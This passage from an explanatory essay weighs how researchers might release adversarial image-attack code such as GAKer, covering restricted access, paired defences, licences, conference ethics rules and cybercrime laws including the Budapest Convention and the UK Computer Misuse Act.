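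Researchers can also share attack code on request. *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes an image attack that makes a search engine's rankings less fair. Its authors share the code only with research universities and companies that develop potentially vulnerable products. They restrict who may have the code rather than how it is used, because the attack also has a legitimate use in auditing. But this excludes independent auditors and journalists, and anyone who receives the code could leak it.

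Grover, a generator of fake news articles, was first released as public code, with the larger model's weights sent only to researchers who asked by email. The weights became public several months later. Restricting weights in this way suits tools that are expensive to train, but it would have been nearly pointless for GAKer.

Another option is to release the attack together with a defence. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware that adapts to detection, publishes its detector. A version of the attack generator is also being prepared, without the parts that would make it a weapon, such as the encryption of the malicious payload. An image attack has no separate payload to remove, because the perturbation is the whole attack.

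A published detector can also help attackers, who can test their images against it and keep those that pass. Grover's designers found that after their detector had filtered out some of the model's articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

Few releases come with a specific remedy. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on language-model agents that carry out hacking tasks. Half of the papers had released source code or prompts. Only four of those 27 disclosed the flaws they had found, restricted access or gave defenders advice specific to language models. If general security advice is included, 41% of the papers with a release offered some countermeasure, compared with 26% of the papers without a release. These papers are not about images, but they show that authors who withhold a tool do not necessarily do more for defenders.

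Licences are the weakest restriction. *DroidBreaker* (2026), which attacks Android malware detectors, comes with public code under a licence that forbids harmful uses. Criminals will ignore the licence, though a company might respect it. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* says its code is for defensive research, yet releases it under the MIT licence, which permits use for any purpose.

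### Conference rules

Major conferences influence these decisions because researchers need to publish in them. CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, warned in its 2023 ethics guidelines that a new adversarial attack might give malicious people unbalanced power, and said "defenses and other mitigation strategies would be expected". ICCV's 2023 *Ethics Guidelines* contain the same passage. ECCV, whose 2026 guidelines derive from CVPR's, asks authors to consider negative effects on society and ways to reduce them.

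Security conferences put more weight on sharing. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* requires authors to share their code and data, and warns that even a conditionally accepted paper may be rejected if they don't. Papers accepted for the 2026 meeting also had to include an appendix analysing how the work affects the people concerned. Authors who cannot share their materials must address this in a separate appendix on open science.

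The 2026 template for CCS, another large security conference, allows authors to withhold materials if releasing an adversarial method too early would put deployed systems at risk. It encourages them to share partial, synthetic or redacted versions so that reviewers can still judge the method. Financial Cryptography and Data Security's *Ethics and Etiquette* has no similar presumption of release in its opening rules, but warns that the conference may reject papers that raise significant ethical or legal concerns.

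One conference can therefore press an author to publish code while another presses for a defence. A defence added to satisfy reviewers may not help much if people using the attack can easily get around it.

### Laws on attack tools

The main treaty is the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention). Article 6 requires member countries to criminalise making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or with the working of a computer system. The person must act without right and intend that someone will use the program for one of these crimes. The article also covers possessing a tool with that intent, although countries may opt out of parts of the article.

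Paragraph 2 excludes tools made or distributed for other purposes, such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. A researcher who publishes an attack generator for testing vision models should normally be safe under this wording, even if a criminal later uses it. Someone who advertised the same code as a way to get past other people's face-recognition logins would find it harder to invoke the exception.

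Most uses of adversarial images also probably fall outside the listed crimes. Fooling a face login to enter somebody's account is illegal access, but making a photo service label a church as a dog hardly interferes with the service's operation. The convention covers computer-related fraud in a separate article that Article 6 does not list.

National laws can be stricter than the treaty. Section 3A of the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a tool while believing that someone is likely to use it for a computer crime, even if the supplier does not want that. A researcher who posts code publicly may struggle to say what they believed about thousands of unknown users.

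In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also forbids causing damage by knowingly sending a program, information or a command to a computer. Musser and colleagues note that the law defines damage broadly, as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. That could cover some attackers who send an adversarial image, but publishing code is a different act. The experts at their workshop advised against new laws aimed at adversarial machine learning, because a ban on "AI hacking" could easily cover too much, and because malicious attacks are probably already illegal under other laws.

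### The decision for GAKer

GAKer is of limited use to attackers because it seldom makes other models predict target classes it was not trained on, and the public method S4ST succeeds far more often. GAKer's advantage is speed. If it is as fast as the older generator HGN, it could alter 100,000 photographs in about 25 minutes, compared with 40 hours for S4ST at its published speed. That would matter to an attacker flooding a moderation filter, but not to one who needs a single image that works.

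Publishing the idea and the code therefore seems right. It lets other researchers check a new claim about unknown classes and gives attackers little that they did not already have. Releasing the trained weights would save users from doing the training themselves, which helps testers without a graphics card as much as attackers without one. A public collection of images that currently fool named services would be harder to justify, because the vendors can use the images just as well if they receive them privately.

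The answer would change for a generator that could make most commercial models interpret an image as any other picture the attacker chose, as reliably as the best iterative attacks do. Each image would take almost no compute to produce, and vendors would have no quick fix. If training the generator took thousands of hours on expensive hardware, withholding the weights would exclude many attackers. The team could still lend the weights to vendors and a few outside testers who agreed to check the results.

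AnyAttack had some success on commercial models of its time. Its weights are already public, so its designers can no longer release it in stages.
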